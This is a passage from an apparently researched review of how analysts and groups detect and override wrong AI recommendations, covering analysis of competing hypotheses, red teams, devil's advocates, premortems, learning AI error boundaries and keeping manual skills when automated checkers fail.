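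Double counting can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a second AI tool summarises the first system's output for the morning briefing, and the analyst enters the summary as a new item with the same ratings. The totals become −2 for an attack, −3 for an exercise and −4 for resupply, so ACH now favours an attack. With likelihood ratios, the odds of an attack against an exercise rise from 1:5 to 4:5, although nothing new has happened on the ground. A third copy would raise them to 16:5. This mistake is easy to make in an ACH matrix because analysts rate each item separately and have nowhere to record that one depends on another.

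### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran one of the few experiments on ACH with working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to either half a day of ACH training or a control group that received the training afterwards. Most of the analysts were new to the job, and their average experience was 14 months.

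Everyone then had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the 12 facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda as the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46%.

ACH made no detectable difference to the answer. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 control analysts who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better. But it doesn't support the claim in Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method is a "surprisingly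 effective, proven process".

Dhami and colleagues also coded the analysts' written work, which shows where the method helped and where it did not:

| | ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion was sensitive to changes | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
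| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Neglecting base rates hurt accuracy because the 12 facts alone fitted the Conda and a much smaller tribe, the Acanda, about equally well, as dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows. Only the base rates, 30% against 5%, clearly separated the two. This makes the task a hard and perhaps unfair test of ACH, but analysts face the same problem when they assess a warning about a rare event.

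Even after training, most analysts did not follow ACH's scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Five of the 25 followed it, while 19 also counted evidence in favour. Those 19 were probably right to, since the rule discards information. Dhami and colleagues also mention a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite training and repeated instructions, and a Ministry of Defence handbook that describes the method but gives a different scoring rule. An agency that mandates ACH therefore cannot assume that its analysts all apply it the same way.

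### What recalibration and averaging achieved

After the written task, the same 50 analysts estimated the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. Each analyst's estimates should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points in the control group and 26 in the ACH group. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that ACH helped.

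The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But the ACH users who rated the evidence best were hardly more accurate than the others. They seem to have lost the advantage when they combined the evidence into an answer.

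Two statistical corrections improved accuracy more than the training did. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it further, to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people.

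These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the corrections. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's error even after adjustment. Both corrections pull extreme answers towards the middle, and that alone reduces error on a task like this one. But the average of all 50 did better than answering 25% throughout, and larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, so averaging must have extracted some real knowledge.

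An agency could apply both corrections to analysts who work with AI, at little cost and without asking anyone to reason differently. But averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share. If all the analysts read the same wrong AI summary and move towards it, their average moves too. So the agency would have to collect at least some of the estimates before anyone saw the machine's answer.

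### Bias, accuracy and range

Other tests of ACH have measured bias rather than accuracy. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 people a more realistic problem than the short puzzles used in most research on the subject. They found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no background in intelligence. The experienced participants had shown less of it to begin with. ACH did not make either group more willing to switch hypotheses, which an analyst has to do after starting out with a machine's wrong answer.

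A later British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or gave information undue weight because of its place in the sequence. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a large effect but less than an even chance of detecting a medium one. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on how participants viewed its information. A machine has no obvious motive to lie, so analysts who judge credibility this way may examine its output less closely than an informant's.

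Some results are more favourable. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that a different procedure, the "method for defining analytical questions", improved accuracy on a surveillance task. It attributes the gain to participants noticing critical information they might otherwise have overlooked. If that holds more widely, defining the questions first could help analysts avoid omission errors.

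Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from this small body of work. Coulthart evaluated 12 core techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. He found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against the central idea of ACH. He also found that conflict tends to improve analysis and that working face to face makes groups less creative. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the findings on creativity and weighing evidence, though it was far too small to settle either. But in a 2017 article, Coulthart rated ACH as effective and the evidence for it as highly credible.

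That rating is hard to defend. A more recent critical review found only six experiments on ACH and concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may harm it. The reviewers said parts of ACH might be useful but advised agencies to stop mandating it. One of the two reviewers had also worked on the experiment with the tribes, so the review isn't a fully independent check on that result, but the small number of experiments is a bigger problem.

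Artner and colleagues read finished intelligence papers and found explicit use of structured techniques in six of 29 CIA assessments, eight of 20 papers on selected topics from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and four of 14 products from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments across the US agencies. Papers that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, while the others tended to predict that current trends would continue.

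A broader range of outcomes would help someone checking a machine that offers only one. But Artner and colleagues did not measure whether the papers proved right, and they presented their review as a pilot. Analysts may also choose these techniques for topics that are already uncertain, or when they have more time. Most of the papers they describe used alternative scenarios, and a few used indicators or an assumptions check. None was built around ACH, so the review provides no evidence to offset that method's poor results in experiments.

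### The audit trail

Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) argue that structured techniques can make analysts' judgements less consistent. Dhami and colleagues found some support for this. Only one of the 25 analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine controls whose scoring the researchers could check. Critics of ACH blame much of this on vague instructions, which do not specify how to choose hypotheses, what counts as "inconsistent", or how to judge whether an item of evidence is useful.

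Chang and Tetlock have also warned that correcting one bias can create the opposite one, especially when analysts aren't biased in the way their trainers assume. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so a technique that makes analysts doubt themselves more could make those forecasts worse. Similarly, a technique that makes them doubt a machine more could lead to more needless overrides as well as more correct ones.

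Defenders reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that they are valuable because they show a commander the assumptions, indicators and rejected alternatives behind an assessment, so the commander can judge how robust it is. Heuer likewise recommended ACH for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered. Artner and colleagues add that readers can use such a record to challenge the conclusion with different assumptions or information.

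This is a good reason to keep a written record, especially when a machine contributed to the answer. A reviewer who sees "AI system judges attack likely" in its own row can ask what sources the system had used, but may not know to ask if the judgement is merged into a paragraph.

However, a matrix does not necessarily record how the analyst reached the conclusion. Nine of Dhami's 25 ACH users gave a final answer that did not match their own revised matrix. Someone who read only the answer would assume that the matrix supported it, so the audit trail is most useful when a reviewer compares the two. Artner and colleagues also found that most papers with alternative scenarios did not explain how the scenarios were developed, so using a structured technique does not guarantee transparency either.

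### Generative AI in intelligence work

*AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) describes AI as affecting the entire intelligence cycle, as well as targeting decisions and the control of escalation. Language models can translate foreign reports, filter and summarise large collections of documents, suggest hypotheses and draft the assessment.

Using a model to generate hypotheses influences the analysis before formal checking begins. If the model's output frames the question as "when will the attack come?", an analyst may never consider that the activity could be an exercise. Fluent summaries can also make analysts think they understand a subject when they don't, and junior analysts who draft with a model may learn less because they have fewer arguments with senior colleagues.

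One proposal in the US intelligence community is to strengthen or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques, to keep human thinking at the centre of analysis. Its supporters would also require analysts to mark what an AI contributed, record their prompts, consult several models, learn the models' limitations, and check afterwards whether AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

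The diagnosis is persuasive, but existing experiments give little support for requiring ACH as the remedy. Those experiments tested how people handle ordinary evidence and found little or no gain in accuracy. No published experiment appears to have given analysts wrong AI output and compared those who used a structured technique with those who did not, so it is unknown whether ACH leads analysts to override a larger share of wrong recommendations, or how many right ones it leads them to reject.

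ACH could even make analysts more likely to accept a false alarm about a rare event, since ACH users were much less likely than the control group to use base rates. In the convoy example, if an attack and an exercise are the only possibilities, the probability of an attack after the system's report is about 17%. An analyst who ignores base rates would put it at 80%. An agency could probably prevent this error by adding base rates to the procedure, but then it would no longer be mandating standard ACH.

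The experiment with the tribes also did not test whether analysts could think of hypotheses themselves. The scenario named all four, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them. In real work, nobody supplies the list, and thinking of an explanation that the machine did not mention may be the most valuable thing an analyst does. Kretz and colleagues did count hypotheses in their studies, and found that ACH did not consistently outperform two other techniques. But their 27 participants were junior engineers, not analysts, and some of those who weren't supposed to use ACH already knew it.

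A few parts of the procedure seem worth keeping for work with AI, although they are supported more by reasoning than by tests. Analysts could write down their hypotheses before opening the model's output. This resembles the forcing steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested, and carries the same risk that people will cling to their first answer. As a sensitivity check, analysts could also remove the machine's judgement and see whether the conclusion changes. In the convoy matrix, removing it turns a tie into a clear preference for an exercise, so the analyst can see that the case for an attack depends on the system. Fifteen of Dhami's 25 ACH users carried out a sensitivity check, compared with one person in the control group, so training seems to get people to do this.

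The value of the other recommendations depends on how agencies carry them out. Marking AI contributions takes little time and would help analysts notice when two items come from the same source. Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text or given the same reports may not. Requiring structured techniques could defeat the purpose, since a language model can fill in an ACH matrix in seconds. The analyst would then have a complete set of ratings that only repeated the model's output. Artner and colleagues warned, before such models existed, that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". Analysts told them in interviews that the techniques already take too long for work with short deadlines, so analysts will be strongly tempted to delegate them.

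Agencies also have better-supported alternatives, at least for confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues point to experiments in which people judged conflicting evidence more fairly after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. An analyst could ask, "Would I have accepted this system's report if it had said 'exercise'?" They also cite a video game that showed players their own biases and gave them feedback and practice, and a single session reduced bias for at least two months. None of these experiments involved AI advice, but both methods take far less time than filling in a matrix for every assessment.

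### Evidence without a recommendation

Agencies could also change what the machine shows. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which lets the person choose hypotheses to explore and presents evidence for and against each one, instead of recommending an answer and explaining it. For the convoy, it might show that the bridging equipment is evidence for an attack over resupply and that the soldiers' leave is evidence against an attack.

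This resembles ACH with the machine supplying the ratings, but it doesn't have to use ACH's scoring rule. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that uses "weight of evidence", the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Evidence for a hypothesis therefore counts as well as evidence against it, and an item that fits every hypothesis equally well has a weight of zero.

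In their user experiments, people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who saw a recommendation. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. The design slightly increased under-reliance compared with giving a recommendation, but the result is encouraging because people became more accurate overall, not just more willing to disagree. However, the participants were not intelligence analysts working with secret and possibly deceptive reports, and the balance between caught errors and needless overrides could differ with a more accurate machine.

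Withholding the verdict removes an obvious anchor, but the analyst still depends on the machine to find and weigh the evidence. If the system misreads a photograph of the bridging equipment, that mistake will appear as evidence for an attack, and an analyst may question it less than an explicit recommendation. If the system never received the army's announcement of an exercise, it can't include the announcement as evidence. An analyst can supply it only if they know that armies usually announce exercises and can look for the announcement outside the system.

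## Do red teams and devil's advocates help people challenge a recommendation?

An analyst who finds the army's announcement of an exercise still has to raise it, perhaps in a meeting where everyone else has accepted the system's warning of an attack. Organisations have long tried to make this easier by appointing people to disagree. A military or intelligence red team is a group with this job, while a devil's advocate is usually one person who argues against whatever the others favour.

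AI developers use "red teaming" differently, to mean testing a system for faults before anyone relies on it. In the convoy example, an intelligence red team would challenge the judgement that an attack is coming. An AI red team would have examined the system months earlier, and might have reported that it often misclassifies exercises as attacks when bridging equipment is present.

Red teams and devil's advocates could both lead to better overrides. A devil's advocate gives people an occasion to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves, and may raise new ones. A red team can report faults in the AI, which helps users see which recommendations to doubt. Fault reports should therefore directly improve users' ability to distinguish bad recommendations from good ones (d′), whereas a devil's advocate may only make people more willing to override any recommendation.

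### Appointed dissent

In the 1980s, management researchers tested whether organised conflict improves group decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three procedures. In devil's advocacy, one part of the group criticised a plan drawn up by the other. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus. Both conflict procedures produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to keep working together. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) extended the comparison to middle managers involved in strategic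 planning.

Other experiments used as their baseline a group that received an expert's advice with nobody arguing against it. Many people receive advice from a machine in much the same way. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from earlier research that both techniques improve group performance over this baseline. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments found the advantage more clearly for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry.

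However, strategy problems rarely have known correct answers. A group that writes a better plan after an argument may not have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and the researchers did not set out to count needless overrides.

Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed dissenter could match a real one. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), an adaptation of her book, describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. Two always shared the participant's view that compensation should be low. A third agreed in one condition, argued sincerely for high compensation in another, and argued for it at the experimenter's request in the last. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments, so any difference in their effects had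 to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view instead of considering other views. In another experiment, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) counted and rated participants' solutions, and varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

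In an interview for Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue with someone who is only pretending. She adds that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. When a group has accepted a machine's correct recommendation, a mistaken dissenter could therefore free people to reject it.

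Role-played dissent can be better than none but still worse than real dissent, so an organisation should look for people who actually disagree before it appoints a devil's advocate. If people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, the person who disagrees with it most can argue against it sincerely. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with AI advice, and it works only if someone in the group can still reach a judgement without the AI.

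### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem lets people criticise a plan without anyone having to play the opponent. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) asks the team to assume that its plan has failed and work out why. Members write down their reasons privately, then read them out in turn. Someone who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can explain an imaginary failure without seeming disloyal. To test a machine's recommendation, the leader could say, "We followed the system's warning, and it was wrong. What happened?"

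Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he says found a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the participants gave about 30% more reasons, but that the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

The best-known test is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010). According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing either pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose the most in the premortem group.

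Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, and the experiment could not show whether it did.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a response to a university security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did one in a group. A reviewer may therefore be able to use the method alone, though a study this small could easily miss a difference between the two.

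Two experiments measured performance instead of confidence. Collins describes one by Gallop and colleagues, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a premortem found more risks than teams that brainstormed, counting only those that a panel rated both creative and plausible. They also found more of the hard-to-predict problems that planners had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. In the other experiment, reported in Peabody's thesis *Improving Planning* (2017), 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They committed fewer fouls and fixated less with a premortem than with the standard military procedure, and they took no longer.

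Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports less encouraging results from work with Duke and Schweitzer. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced people's overconfidence but led them to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem were also no more likely than others to do research, revise their predictions or take other steps to improve the result. Reviewers who respond to a premortem this way would still accept the machine's recommendation, even though they felt less sure of it.

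### Language models as devil's advocates

Having a language model play devil's advocate spares a colleague from being unpopular. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 online participants in 120 groups, mostly of three. The participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and answered again. The majority answer became the group's decision.

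The language model GPT-3.5-turbo argued against the AI's prediction in some groups and against the group's initial majority in others. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. A control group had no devil's advocate.

The researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes out of the predictive AI's training data so that it would do badly on them. In the experiment it was right for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

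Only one design, the advocate that kept arguing against the AI, significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269), which is at most about seven percentage points, because a right-or-wrong result has a standard deviation of no more than about 0.5. The p-value was 0.047, so the gain would not remain significant after correcting for testing four designs against the control. It came mainly from defendants like those in the training data, not from the ones on whom the AI did worst. No design significantly reduced acceptance of wrong predictions.

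Chiang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as more appropriate reliance on AI, but greater suspicion alone could have produced it. Suppose that groups have a d′ of 0.5, and that an advocate makes them override 20% of right recommendations instead of 10%:

| | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden | Joint accuracy, AI right 56% of the time | Joint accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
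|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 10% | 22% | 60% | 83% |
| **After** | 20% | 37% | 61% | 76% |

These groups are no better at spotting errors than before, yet their accuracy rises slightly with the weaker AI. Chiang and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong predictions separately, but the results were too imprecise to show whether groups had become better at telling the two apart.

A devil's advocate told to object every time is equally likely to object to correct and incorrect recommendations (a likelihood ratio of 1), so only the content of its arguments can help. GPT-3.5-turbo, playing this role, was given the defendant's details and the AI's prediction but not which defendants the AI was trained on. It sometimes repeated itself or brought up facts that weren't in the file, and some participants mocked or ignored it. Newer models would argue better, including against correct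 recommendations.

Chiang and colleagues hoped a language model could avoid the weakness of role-played dissent. But they told participants that a devil's advocate would join the discussion, so participants had little reason to treat its objections as sincere.

The groups with the most successful advocate liked the experience least. Their members rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did, and rated their teammates' information as less useful than control participants did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). Nearly 40 years earlier, Schweiger's groups had also made better decisions but been less satisfied.

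Later experiments have mostly looked at people whose colleagues outnumber or outrank them. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said a language-model advocate made them feel less isolated, while another doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a model that wrote its own counterarguments with one that reworded a junior member's private objections and presented them anonymously. The model's own counterarguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere, while the rewording often left participants less satisfied and less comfortable speaking up. Such a tool could help someone who has spotted a machine's error but is afraid to say so, but these experiments did not test whether people reject wrong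 AI advice.

Other ways of making people cautious also have difficulty helping them tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with help from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model badly.

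### Learning where the machine fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" in *Beyond Accuracy* for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who knew this boundary exactly, and could see which side each case fell on, would override every wrong recommendation and no right ones.

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test how well people learn an error boundary. In the game, an AI called Marvin judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so they have to work out when Marvin fails. They can accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. They earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earn nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore earns money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be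 right.

Players got better at this with practice. One player had a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. The player first learned to reject Marvin's recommendations for small red circles but kept accepting them for small blue ones. The player then learned to reject those too, but slipped up on a red one again. It took the player about half the game to realise that colour didn't matter.

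Players scored higher when Marvin's failures were defined by a single combination of features, such as red and square, than when they were defined by two. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. They also learned better when Marvin always failed on the same kind of object. If Marvin fails on some small circles and succeeds on others that look identical, a player can learn only that small circles are risky.

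Most real users would probably learn more slowly than the players did. Players found out after every decision whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of them from the analysis. Each condition started with only 25 players.

AI red teams could save users much of this trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers turn what they learn from testing into "behavior descriptions", which tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Training that exposes people to an aid's failures, by contrast, leaves them to discover the pattern themselves.

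Chiang's experiment shows how much such a description might help. Participants practised on defendants like those in the training data, so they had no chance to learn about the group on which the AI did worst. Because each prediction had only two possible answers, someone who reversed every prediction for that group and followed the rest would have been right 62.5% of the time overall, compared with about 56% for the AI alone. But the AI's accuracy of 37.5% on that group was based on just eight profiles. On the larger test set it was right for 48% of such defendants, so reversing its predictions would have gained very little. A court would also have good reason to reject a rule that depends on race.

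A fault report should therefore include how often a failure occurs as well as an example. Testers search for failures deliberately and may find some that users will almost never meet. If a system misreads a certain kind of scan 5% of the time, replacing its answer every time helps only if the reviewer is right on more than 95% of those scans. In Bansal's game, the button always gave the correct answer, but a real reviewer has to find that answer, which takes skill at the task as well as knowledge of the system.

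Fault reports may also lead users to assume that the system is reliable wherever no weakness is listed, and so to make more omission errors in those cases. A report should list what the testers examined, so that users don't mistake an untested case for a safe one.

An AI's pattern of failures has to stay the same long enough for users to benefit from knowing it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues warn that an update can make an AI more accurate but the human-AI team less effective, because users' past experience no longer tells them when to trust the AI. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, they argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. At the least, a red team should repeat its tests after an update and tell users which failures have disappeared and which are new.

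It is unclear how far these lessons apply to language models. A written question has far more features than a coloured shape, and small changes in wording may change the model's answer, so there may be no rule simple enough to remember for when the model is wrong. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### What a red team needs

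A red team has to be independent of the people whose judgement it challenges, or its members may soften their objections to protect their careers. When the judgement came from an AI system, the team should also be independent of that system. A team that uses the same model to write its objections could miss whatever the model missed.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describe an external red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the US defence department from 2002 to 2007. They say that across a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the sponsors always learned something new from a premortem. Miller led the team, so this is not a neutral assessment, and learning something new is an easy standard to meet. Still, their account suggests that the sponsors were willing to listen.

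Miller and Rosenblum warn that internal opponents can use a premortem's findings to discredit a strategy, that the findings can leak, and that people can keep raising risks until a plan is too cautious to achieve much. They therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This secrecy may encourage candour, but without a record, later readers lose the audit trail that makes structured techniques such as ACH useful to them, and nobody can check how often the red team was right. A leader who accepts every objection will override many recommendations needlessly, so some record, even a confidential one, is worth the risk of a leak.

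Red teams and devil's advocates need access to evidence at least as much as permission to object. *Uncovering hidden profiles* examines devil's advocacy in teams where each member has a different clue and the team needs every clue to find the best option. Such teams often fail to share what they know. A red team that reads only the machine's summary has no extra evidence to offer, however free it is to disagree. The instructions for the language model in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) address this problem. The model must choose a rival to the group's preferred job applicant and argue for that person using facts a particular participant has, without inventing any.

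Proposing a rival explanation takes more skill than finding fault. Anyone can ask whether the convoy system is biased, and GPT-3.5-turbo generated that kind of question about the AI in Chiang's experiment. To argue that the convoy is on an exercise, a red team has to know what armies take on exercises, when they cancel leave, and which reports would distinguish an exercise from an attack. None of these experiments compared expert red teams with inexperienced ones on AI recommendations, so the value of that knowledge is a matter of judgement. But if an agency staffs its red team with people who have only worked from the system's output, it can't expect them to think of much that the system left out.

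## What does it take to keep the skill, and is it worth the cost?

An agency that wants analysts who can still think without the system has to give them time to work without it. Nuclear power and aviation already require a minimum amount of similar practice.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules require reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

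In a highly automated plant, an operator could meet this minimum mostly by watching, and Bainbridge argued that watching does little to preserve the ability to take over. The tests and drills probably protect that ability better. Operators must pass an operating test every year, and the standard training programme has them rehearse a long list of procedures and faults, including a loss of coolant every year and the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They can use a simulator for both.

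The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the relevant type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, within the previous 90 days. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule does not specify how much of this a pilot must fly by hand, and it does not cover the hours between takeoff and landing.

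### Advice that nobody measured

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert suggested flying by hand when the workload was low and keeping the automation on during busy periods and for procedures that required it. The FAA (2022) still listed the alert as related guidance nine years later.

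In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew manually and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. European policies vary just as widely. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, some airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a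 certain altitude.

Asking pilots how much they practise is a poor substitute for testing them. The Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When flying with only basic instruments, the group's average scores on the manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4. Basic instruments are harder to use than a normal cockpit display, so pilots may fly by hand well enough on an ordinary day and still struggle after a serious failure. Official tests can also fail to reveal this weakness because they allow some automation. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations.

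The evidence that practice helps is reasonable but mostly correlational. Gan and Gan cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's tests of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. However, pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often. The kind of practice also seems to matter. A 2013 NASA study that the auditors summarise found that pilots' trained responses to scripted, predictable emergencies may not carry over to real flights. Radiologists who practised on a fixed set of well-known difficult cases might have the same problem.

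### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Without a rule, an employer decides how much practice to pay for. Gan, an economist, and his co-author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a model of that decision. In their example, an organisation's staff review software changes with an automated checker. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and the staff then have to find errors without it.

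The model measures evidence in units of d′ squared, where d′ is the measure of how well someone tells errors from sound work. Independent sources of evidence add up:

$$d'^2 = 0.25 + K + G.$$

Here 0.25 is what people can detect without special training, *K* is the skill they have gained from practice and training, and *G* is what the checker adds. When the checker is down, *G* is zero. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound changes, the share of errors they detect is

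$$P(\text{detect}) = \Phi(d' - 1.645),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*.

Gan and Gan compared three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. The table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails:

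| Checker | *G* | Skill kept (*K*) | Routine work kept for practice | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker working, d′ squared is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is about 4.09 and detection is 99.3%. When the checker fails, d′ squared falls to 0.73, so d′ is about 0.85 and detection is 21.5%, not much better than the 12.6% that people without special training would manage.

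The organisation lets the skill go because it adds so little on ordinary days. With the weak checker working, raising *K* from 2 to 3 increases detection from about 68% to 76%. With the strong checker working, the gain is only about a tenth of a percentage point, because almost no missed errors are left to catch. If the checker is down, the same increase in *K* raises detection from about 44% to 56%. But in the illustration the checker is down only a fifth of the time, and after a period in which it works, it has a 3% chance of being down in the next. Skill also fades by 15% each period, so the organisation has to keep renewing it.

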